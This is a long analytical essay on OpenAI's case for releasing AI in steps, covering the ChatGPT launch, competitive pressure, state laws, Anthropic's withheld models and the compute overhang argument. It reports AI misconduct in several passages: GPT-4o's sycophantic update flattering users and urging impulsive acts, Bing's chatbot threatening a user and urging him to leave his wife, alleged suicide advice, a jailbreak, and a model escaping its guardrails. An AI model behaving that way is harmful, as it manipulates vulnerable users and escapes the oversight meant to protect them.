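In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited its nine-month staged release of GPT-2 as an example of its old view, writing that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Brundage, who had left the company, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he replied that the staged release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the care, given what people knew at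 the time. He also complained that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to be careful.

Brundage was right about the history. OpenAI followed the argument for releasing AI in steps when it released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and looked for misuse in between, and the misuse it feared in 2019 did not depend on AGI arriving suddenly. Altman's recollection is also closer to Brundage's than to his company's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, also from 2025, he regretted some of the language OpenAI had used about GPT-2, but said that the staff hadn't known whether the model was safe and had wanted society to come along with them.

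Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, defended the staged release in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, which it could not have undone. Publication turned out to cause no harm, but OpenAI learned this while it could still stop. Calling the caution excessive because no harm followed is outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found in how people judged surgeons. A developer that treats every harmless release as proof that it was too careful will also keep relaxing its precautions until a release does harm.

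### Small steps taken quickly

Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's founding argument in 2015, responded to the new one in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that the argument supports gradual release but not fast research. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one AI, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them.

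The objection is that steps can be small and still come too quickly for society to adjust. Suppose that ten equal steps lead to AGI and that society needs a year to adjust to each. If developers take one step a year, society can keep up. If they take one every two months, the sixth step arrives while people are still adjusting to the first, and all ten are finished in less than two years. The steps are equally small in both cases, so a preference for small steps doesn't justify the faster schedule.

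Alexander thought the faster schedule was harmful because it left less time to learn how to control AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected they had overreacted, but he blamed OpenAI for much of the acceleration. He compared OpenAI's statement to one from an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat.

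Alexander suggested three arguments that OpenAI's leaders might really have in mind. A careful developer with a two-year lead might do best to save it for the end, when researchers would have dangerous systems to study. Fast research now might leave less room for a sudden jump later. And if a weak AI did something frightening early on, the world would have longer to respond. Each argument trades time now for a smaller amount of more valuable time later. Alexander doubted that anyone would get that later time. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so no lead had lasted. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty to study. Companies and governments would also have to behave well at the critical moment, when the temptation not to would be greatest.

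OpenAI had conceded part of this in the statement Alexander criticised. It wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that slowing down at critical moments may be important just to give society time to adapt. It disagreed with Alexander about when those moments would come.

Society has paid attention to the AI it can see, but has adapted to it less well than the argument for releasing AI in steps predicted. Within about two months of ChatGPT's release, New York City and other school districts had banned it, and Altman had gone to Washington to explain it to lawmakers. MIRI noticed that policymakers also began to take the dangers of AI more seriously. A secret system could not have had these effects. But a school ban is only a first reaction. Working out how to teach, regulate or plan a career around a technology takes much longer, and the technology has usually changed by then.

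### Sudden changes, and when to stop

Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that releasing models in steps was helpful for the time being, with proper precautions, but he disputed the assumption that progress would stay continuous. He thought it could include phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threats, and that GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, among others, might already have been such points. In the worst case, greater capability causes alignment methods to fail just when it makes failure most dangerous. Lessons that a developer correctly drew from earlier releases could then be wrong for the next one.

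He concluded that iterative deployment is good only if the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI's plans are weakest on this point. In 2023, Alexander had asked OpenAI to say exactly what would trigger its promises of restraint. By 2025 it had a Preparedness Framework, internal rules for weighing severe risks, and had considered intermediate options such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing only the tools an AI had developed. But it also wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it would work hard to reduce them so that people could have the benefits. That describes a delay, and OpenAI didn't explain what it would do if it couldn't reduce the risks.

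Mowshowitz also rejected the comparison with a Rorschach test. He thought ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a huge increase in AI use and spending, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. These effects don't depend on whether progress is continuous, so someone who expects perfectly smooth progress can still think the release was harmful because it made everything happen sooner.

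The argument for releasing AI in steps assumes, without stating it, that releasing one system does not much affect how soon the next ones arrive. If a release attracts enough money and competitors, it shortens the adjustment period it was supposed to provide. OpenAI had listed an accelerated race among the possible downsides of deployment, but treated it as a problem that might arise later.

### How OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT

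OpenAI's staff built the chatbot well before deciding to release it. They began in early 2022, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), because they wanted to train a language model on human feedback, and conversation provides a lot of it. The first outside testers were lukewarm and didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert bots for particular professions but lacked the right data. Forbes, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reported that Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot that autumn. "None of us were that enamored by it," said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

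By then OpenAI had a much better model. It had finished training GPT-4 in August, according to Altman, and planned to release it with a chatbot early in 2023. In mid-November its executives changed their minds. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, whose column Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reported that employees suddenly heard they had two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model. His sources said some executives feared that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and thought that an early release would bring in feedback to improve GPT-4.

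Reuters later identified the rival as Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers. In its June 2026 report, carried by Daily Sabah, four people said that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spurred Altman to tell staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. The journalist Karen Hao has also written that a rumour about Anthropic set the date, and that the rumour was false. Anthropic did have a chatbot, since it had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022. But it was holding Claude back for safety research and did not launch it until a few months after ChatGPT, so OpenAI apparently rushed to beat a launch that was not imminent.

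Many employees had doubts about the plan. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), some wanted to wait for GPT-4 or at least for something more polished. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, after it produced false research. Altman and John Schulman, a co-founder who had championed a general-purpose chatbot, argued that it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Two colleagues recall that Schulman had the deciding vote. Altman told Stratechery that most people were against the idea until he finally said "Let's do it". Nobody disputes that the work was rushed, but accounts differ on when the decision was made. Altman placed it around Thanksgiving (24 November), while the others put it at least a week earlier.

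About fifty friends and relatives of the staff had tried the prototype, and roughly one in ten used it every day. Most of the system was already built, but its vulnerabilities were untested, so the team spent much of the fortnight trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. Chen recalls that on the night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. The company was still debating whether to go ahead. According to a summary of The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, staff also had concerns about readiness, and Altman pushed for the launch to beat competitors and see how people would use the product.

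In a poll on the company's internal chat, most employees guessed that between 10,000 and 50,000 people would use ChatGPT, and colleagues called a guess of one million wildly optimistic. A different Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on how many users ChatGPT would get in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. It adds that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, at least twenty times what most people in the poll had guessed.

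This error both supports and weakens the argument for iterative deployment. It is striking evidence that a laboratory can't foresee what the public will do with its product, but a company that underestimates its audience by a factor of twenty also can't tell how large a step it is taking. ChatGPT had an enormous effect on society even though it was a tiny technical step, since customers had already been using a similar model for months through OpenAI's paid interface. OpenAI had been measuring its steps by the model's ability, when much of the effect came from a free website that anyone could use.

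### Did the argument cause the launch?

Learning from users was clearly one of OpenAI's motives for releasing ChatGPT. Brundage and his colleagues had published most of the argument for releasing AI in steps in March 2022, before the launch, and OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT had a section headed "Iterative deployment". OpenAI invited users to report harmful answers and offered up to $500 in credits for the best reports. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, later told Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the company had seen the release as a "research preview", meant partly to fix flaws with the public's help.

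The part of the argument about giving society time to adapt is much harder to find in the records from the time. The launch announcement discusses feedback, faults and risks but does not mention giving governments or institutions time to adjust. Most of the staff would have had little reason to think about preparing the world for AGI, since they expected only 50,000 users.

Altman may have been an exception. He told Stratechery that he had worried about releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together, because the public would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, a test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. So he wanted to release the interface first with a weaker model. That is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, and it fits what OpenAI did. But he gave this account more than two years after the launch, having defended it many times. Roose's sources,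 who spoke within about ten weeks of the launch, mentioned rivals and feedback.

The way OpenAI launched ChatGPT is also evidence that the argument for releasing AI in steps was not the main reason for the launch. In March 2022 the company had told other developers that it started with a small user base, studied pilot projects and applied the lessons before expanding. With ChatGPT it went from about fifty testers to the general public in two weeks. If the main purpose had been to learn safely, OpenAI could have gotten plenty of feedback from a few thousand invited users, and all of its safety staff would have known about the launch.

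Competition explains the date far better. Kahn notes that OpenAI was also raising money, though the company called the timing coincidental. Mowshowitz described iterative deployment as "primarily a business case" that happened to agree with the safety case for the moment. For ChatGPT that seems about right. The argument made an early release acceptable inside a company that worried about safety, and the hope of getting feedback gave the argument some real support. But OpenAI chose the date because it feared Anthropic. The claim about society adapting was mostly a later justification.

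The alternative to the early launch is clearer than in most such cases. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot with GPT-4 between January and March 2023, so the rumour brought the launch forward by only a few months. It also made the launch more gradual, because people used a flawed chatbot for a few months before getting a much stronger one. Under the original plan, the first chatbot they used would have been the stronger one. But launching early left less time for testing, and the next company to rush a release because of a rumour may have a more dangerous model.

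### Safe Superintelligence's opposite bet

Sutskever, who had tested ChatGPT the night before its launch, left OpenAI in May 2024. The next month he founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They planned a "straight shot", selling nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Sutskever told Bloomberg that this would insulate the company from the pressures of a complicated product and a competitive rat race. Within a year investors had valued the company at $32 billion, though it had no product or revenue.

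The plan avoids the problem that Mowshowitz and Alexander saw in ChatGPT. A company that releases nothing doesn't show competitors what works, attract customers who demand the next version, or ship early because of a rumour. The plan also resembles Sutskever's 2016 suggestion to Musk that OpenAI could keep its science private and share the benefits later.

In return, the plan gives up the benefits that OpenAI hoped to gain from releases. Safe Superintelligence would have to find its system's faults without help from the public, and its first release would be a superintelligence, the largest possible step. The plan makes sense only if researchers in one laboratory can tell whether a superintelligence is safe. Secrecy had already made it hard for MIRI to learn whether its research was any good, and MIRI was not building anything dangerous. The founders also relied on patient investors, because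 without revenue the company would need new money if the work took longer than expected.

In November 2025, Sutskever moved away from the strict version of his straight-shot plan, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. His practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time to reach. He also thought that people find it very hard to imagine AI much stronger than what they have seen, so developers need to show it to them. He said that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system had become safer because people used them, found failures and corrected them. He added that even a straight shot would have involved a gradual release at the end, and he still saw value in staying out of the market's daily competition.

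His change of mind lends some support to OpenAI's claims about learning from use and adapting to what people can see, especially because he had built a company on the opposite view. But it is only one person's opinion, and he had not yet released anything that could test it. He also gave no reason for releasing quickly. Showing people a powerful AI so that they can prepare for it is compatible with the long pauses Alexander wanted, and a company with no products to defend could pause more easily than OpenAI could.

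## What followed the release of ChatGPT

The four years since ChatGPT's launch provide a test of the argument for releasing AI in steps. OpenAI has learned a good deal from its users, and lawmakers have started to act. But the launch also set off a race that left less time for learning from users and for making laws.

### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented case of learning from use concerns GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. An update made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

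OpenAI had run automated tests of the update on skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff had also talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also included questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and measured how much they liked it.

The test results were good, except that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose to follow the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

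The trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' approval, and an overly agreeable model will tend to do well on that measure. The update had also added users' ratings as an extra training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

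That is fast, and it supports OpenAI's claim that public use exposes faults. The episode is weaker support for the first premise, that developers can't foresee harm in the laboratory, because some testers had warned that something seemed wrong. OpenAI set their warning aside because of evidence from users. The company has since promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the numbers look good.

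OpenAI also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. By then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. With so many users, even a rare fault can harm many people. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week. A week-long trial with 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of producing one case, while a full release would produce about 500. So only a wide release would reveal the fault, as OpenAI's argument implies, but hundreds of people a week would suffer until somebody recognised the pattern.

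### Deaths and lawsuits

Users noticed the flattery within days because it was conspicuous, but harm that develops in one person's private conversations is much harder to notice. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. As Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, they allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide, and their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for money. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

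OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The number of referrals is evidence that the safeguards were at least partly working, but it also means that the subject kept coming up and that the conversations continued after each referral.

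Many more cases followed. A San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December, 33 cases had been coordinated, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion covering eight of the early cases, which lists five wrongful-death claims over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

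One newer case shows how hard such harm can be to detect. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports on Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. By the father's count, the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. If this account is right, a filter for dangerous requests could have missed much of the conversation.

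Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. They also accuse it of rushing out new models with too little testing. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of accusations than to eight independent ones.

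As of December 2026, the courts had not settled whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible to the families. In April, a federal judge allowed one case, about a man who killed his mother and then himself, to continue. But according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge was deciding whether to wait for similar cases in state courts, not whether OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI has admitted less than the families allege. It has conceded that it released a model that encouraged impulsive actions and negative emotions, that it had no launch test for this, and that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health.

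OpenAI's argument relied on the premise that mistakes do little harm while AI is weak. OpenAI meant harm to humanity as a whole, and in that sense the premise has held, since no AI has caused a catastrophe. But if even a few of the plaintiffs are right, the mistakes have seriously harmed some users and their families.

### How quickly society adapted

ChatGPT had over 100 million users by January 2023, which according to Gizmodo made it the fastest-growing app up to that time. Institutions have been much slower to decide what to do about it than people were to start using it.

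Schools reacted first. New York City dropped its early ban on ChatGPT within months. But by September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, the two largest school districts in the United States had gone back to bans. Education Week reported that New York was banning students in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for students of all ages. The districts had little research to guide them. Two months later, a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test whether AI helps or harms learning.

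Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had worried about for years. In July 2023 Amodei testified to US senators about AI that could cause large-scale destruction. In Europe, ChatGPT and GPT-4 exposed a flaw in the planned AI Act, which the European Union had built around the risks of particular uses. Helen Toner, in comments collected by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked, called this the underlying problem, because systems like GPT-4 represented a significant shift in how AI works. The mismatch would have been harder to notice if nobody outside the laboratories had used such a system. The episode is some of the better evidence for OpenAI's premise about adaptation.

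The first American state laws aimed at frontier developers came later. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster described an Illinois law of July 2026 as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

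These laws are real adaptation, and they address some of the risks OpenAI said it wanted society to prepare for. But California's law took effect just over three years after ChatGPT's launch, and by then OpenAI had gone from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Alexander had complained in 2023 that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to the latest models, and by 2026 it had partly adapted, but to the models of a few years earlier.

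US officials were evidently worried enough about AI to act, but they relied on a trade rule because they had no better tool ready. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz reports that in 2026 the White House shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by imposing export controls late on a Friday afternoon. The administration blamed a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had told it about. Two members of Congress later introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. In Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, one of them, Ted Lieu, cites these models and a separate incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its guardrails.

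International efforts are at an earlier stage. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the US and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, though The Next Web noted that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Later that month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

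The developers have not always helped society to adapt. By September 2026 they were publicly asking for someone to slow the race, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. OpenAI still had no formal policy for telling the public about serious AI incidents, though it said it was working on one. This is a strange omission in a strategy of learning from mistakes, because outsiders can't learn from mistakes they don't hear about.

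### How competitors reacted

Google and Meta had chatbots before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022 Google began offering a limited version of its language model LaMDA through an app, and Meta released BlenderBot. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". In November Meta withdrew another model, Galactica, after three days.

ChatGPT changed attitudes at Google and Meta within weeks. By 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) had relayed a report that Google considered ChatGPT a "code red" threat to its search engine. Google then proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm, and the New York Times reported that the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approvals, according to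 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) warned that any restraint the two companies had shown could now erode.

How much safety was lost depends on why the companies had been cautious. Google's employees gave commercial reasons. A chatbot that returns one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer was harmful. Others attributed the caution to fear of bad publicity. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued that internal critics had never had much power and that Google had lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. If she was right, ChatGPT removed commercial reasons for waiting that had happened to give the public some protection, rather than destroying a strong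 safety culture at Google.

Microsoft had the opposite incentive, because it had invested billions in OpenAI and had little of the search market to lose. It announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". The chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and in a long exchange with Kevin Roose of The New York Times it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft blamed very long conversations and limited users to five turns per conversation, though it began relaxing the limit within days.

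Microsoft learned something from this, but the lesson did not spread widely. In August 2025, on the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT treats people in distress. The company acknowledged that the model's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the same setting in which Bing's chatbot had gone wrong two and a half years earlier.

Bing also made OpenAI's steps less gradual than they looked. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so a much stronger model than ChatGPT's had reached the public before OpenAI announced it. Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, the same month. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described the competition as a race to the bottom in which companies release products before anyone fully understands them. CNAS's *China's Censors Are Afraid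 of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023) reported that by early March virtually every major Chinese technology company also wanted its own chatbot.

There is little sign that ChatGPT made the next steps larger. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before the launch, so the launch can't have affected that model's size. Since the launch, developers have released models more often, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Frequent releases tend to make each step smaller, as OpenAI recommended.

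But the steps came faster. Perrigo describes a frenzy of hype and investment that reshaped the technology industry. In 2024 Amodei told him that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that models two generations later might cost $10 billion. Developers were already building larger models before ChatGPT, but raising such sums would have been far harder without a product that millions of people wanted. The hidden premise, that one release would do little to hasten the next, was therefore wrong.

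OpenAI eventually came under the same pressure it had put on Google. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own because Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. In a memo reported by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI would release a new model the following week and that it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. Built In, a technology news site, accused OpenAI of putting speed ahead of safety. That is one critic's view, but a company racing to release a model within a week will find it hard to delay the launch when a few testers think the model feels slightly off.

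### Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's launch. Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and he decided to keep it inside the company because he feared setting off a race.

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compared OpenAI and Anthropic in a CSET report on costly signals, which are statements or actions that make a promise more believable because the sender would lose something by breaking it or must give something up to keep it. The report judged OpenAI partly by the system card it published with GPT-4, a long document about the model's risks. Researchers liked the card, but the report found that it did little to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic, according to the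 report, had given up revenue by delaying Claude, which showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman's anger about the report contributed to the board crisis a month later.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. As the report noted, the model behind ChatGPT was already in wide use among OpenAI's customers, which may be why it saw no need for detailed new safety tests. OpenAI had also expected the release to be a modest research preview. But the report was right about the effects, and Google's green lane is good evidence of them.

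Its praise for Anthropic needs more qualification. Holding Claude back showed that Anthropic was willing to lose money for caution, and many people in AI safety trusted the company more as a result, but the delay didn't prevent the race. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the delay was right but "not totally clear-cut". In early 2026, in an interview covered by NDTV, he estimated that the world had "probably" gained a few months and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

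ChatGPT appeared roughly three months after Amodei's decision, so if releasing Claude would have started the same race, the delay postponed it by about three months at most. Even that may be an overestimate, since a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot helped persuade OpenAI to rush. OpenAI's leaders had apparently heard that the chatbot existed but not that Anthropic was holding it back, so Anthropic's restraint couldn't reassure them. If Anthropic had announced its decision and its reasons in the autumn of 2022, OpenAI might have felt less hurried, but the announcement would also have told every competitor that such a chatbot was possible.

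### What the public no longer sees

By 2026 the leading developers had partly moved away from releasing every new model to the public. On 7 April Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not release the model publicly. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company considered the model too skilled at cyberattacks to release broadly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers obtained similar models.

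Later releases combined the two approaches. In November 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was similar, but it was divided by model size rather than by what users need the model for.

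Restricted release is arguably an improvement on OpenAI's original argument. Society doesn't adapt all at once, and the people who maintain important software need more warning of a new kind of cyberattack than everyone else. Restricted release also answers part of Mowshowitz's objection that OpenAI had no plan for when to stop. But the company decides who gets the warning, and everyone else has to rely on what it publishes.

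The leading laboratories also have stronger models that hardly anyone outside has used. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not publicly name the algorithms. Keeping the details secret was sensible, but it meant that the public learned about an important new ability from a press statement and could not try the models themselves.

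OpenAI's premise was that people adapt to a technology they can see and try. This prepares them for what is coming only if the models they can use are close to the strongest ones. That was roughly true in early 2023, when OpenAI's best model was only a few months ahead of what the public had. It is less true now, because developers withhold the models with the most dangerous abilities. A school or a parliament that adapts to today's public models may be preparing for the wrong thing. Published test results can narrow the gap, but reading even 244 pages of them does not replace using a model, as OpenAI itself argued when it defended its early releases.

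Keeping a model inside a laboratory also doesn't guarantee outsiders' safety. Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. If a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, people can be harmed before the public has seen anything to adapt to.

### Whether a similar product was coming anyway

Much of this might have happened without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. Anthropic had already finished Claude. Researchers had left Google to found start-ups built around large language models, such as Character.AI, Cohere and Inflection AI. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the technology behind ChatGPT was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot with GPT-4 within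 a few months.

Somebody would therefore very likely have released a good chatbot in 2023, but it is less certain that the reaction would have been the same. BlenderBot was already public and had caused no panic. Google had reasons to protect its search business, and it missed the date Lemoine gave for LaMDA. A cautious release by Google might have spread chatbots without frightening anybody, since no other company had as much to lose from them. But a launch with GPT-4, as OpenAI originally planned, could have caused an even greater shock. The most reasonable guess is that the November launch brought the race forward by between a few months and a year.

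OpenAI's defenders can argue that the company deserves little blame for the AI race because a rival would have released a similar chatbot anyway. By the same reasoning, OpenAI deserves little credit for drawing the attention of governments and the public to AI.

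## The argument for building AGI early, while computing power is scarce

OpenAI argued in its February 2023 statement that AGI would probably be safer if it arrived while computing power was still scarce. If it came later, a huge stock of chips might already be available to the first AGI. This argument gives a reason to build AGI quickly, which the case for releasing AI in steps does not.

People who worry about a stockpile of computing power call it a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the term in *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which someone could divert a lot of hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Other writers use the term for how far developers could suddenly scale up their training runs.

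### How many copies the world's chips could run

The number of copies of the first AGI that the world can run at once equals the number of suitable chips divided by the number each copy needs. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips in January 2026 had the combined computing power of just over 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. If one copy needed 1,000 H100s, a number chosen only for illustration, an AGI that arrived that month could have run at most about 15,000 copies.

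The table shows the effect of a delay on computing power. In the middle column, spending on chips stays level, so computing power doubles every 2.5 years only because chips become better value. The last column uses the 2.6-fold yearly growth in capacity that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026.

| AGI arrives | Copies, with level spending | Copies, with 2.6-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
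| January 2026 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Two years later | 26,000 | 101,000 |
| Five years later | 60,000 | 1.8 million |

More copies could mean a harder takeoff because the copies could work on AI themselves. An algorithm that halves the computing power each copy needs would double the number of copies without new chips, and 1.8 million researchers would presumably find such algorithms sooner than 15,000 would. A small population would also have to wait for factories to make more hardware if it wanted to grow that way, which would give people more time to study the first AGI and react to it.

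### OpenAI's version and the proposed pause

OpenAI sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. Many of its staff thought the safest combination was AGI coming soon with a slow takeoff. Lovely's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* quotes OpenAI's statement that an early AGI would probably have a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". OpenAI also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. This separate claim was more plausible when only a handful of companies, nearly all Western, were at the frontier.

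A late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be even better than an early one, because people would have more time beforehand. OpenAI's argument works only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In that case, it is an argument for giving up some years before AGI in return for more time during the transition.

The idea predates OpenAI's statement. In December 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) listed several reasons people had given for thinking that speed might be safer. One was that if the money available for hardware grows by a certain amount each year, pushing ahead now forces slower progress later. Grace called such arguments plausible but knew of no decisive analysis of any of them.

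Scott Alexander's reconstruction of the argument on Astral Codex Ten put more weight on algorithms. He argued that if researchers find the easy improvements now, a moderately superhuman AI can't find them later and use them to leap ahead unnoticed. It would need more computers, which he expected to accumulate "slowly and conspicuously". A developer that had just spent $100 million on computers would take a while to raise $1 billion for more, and people would probably notice a rogue AI ordering that many.

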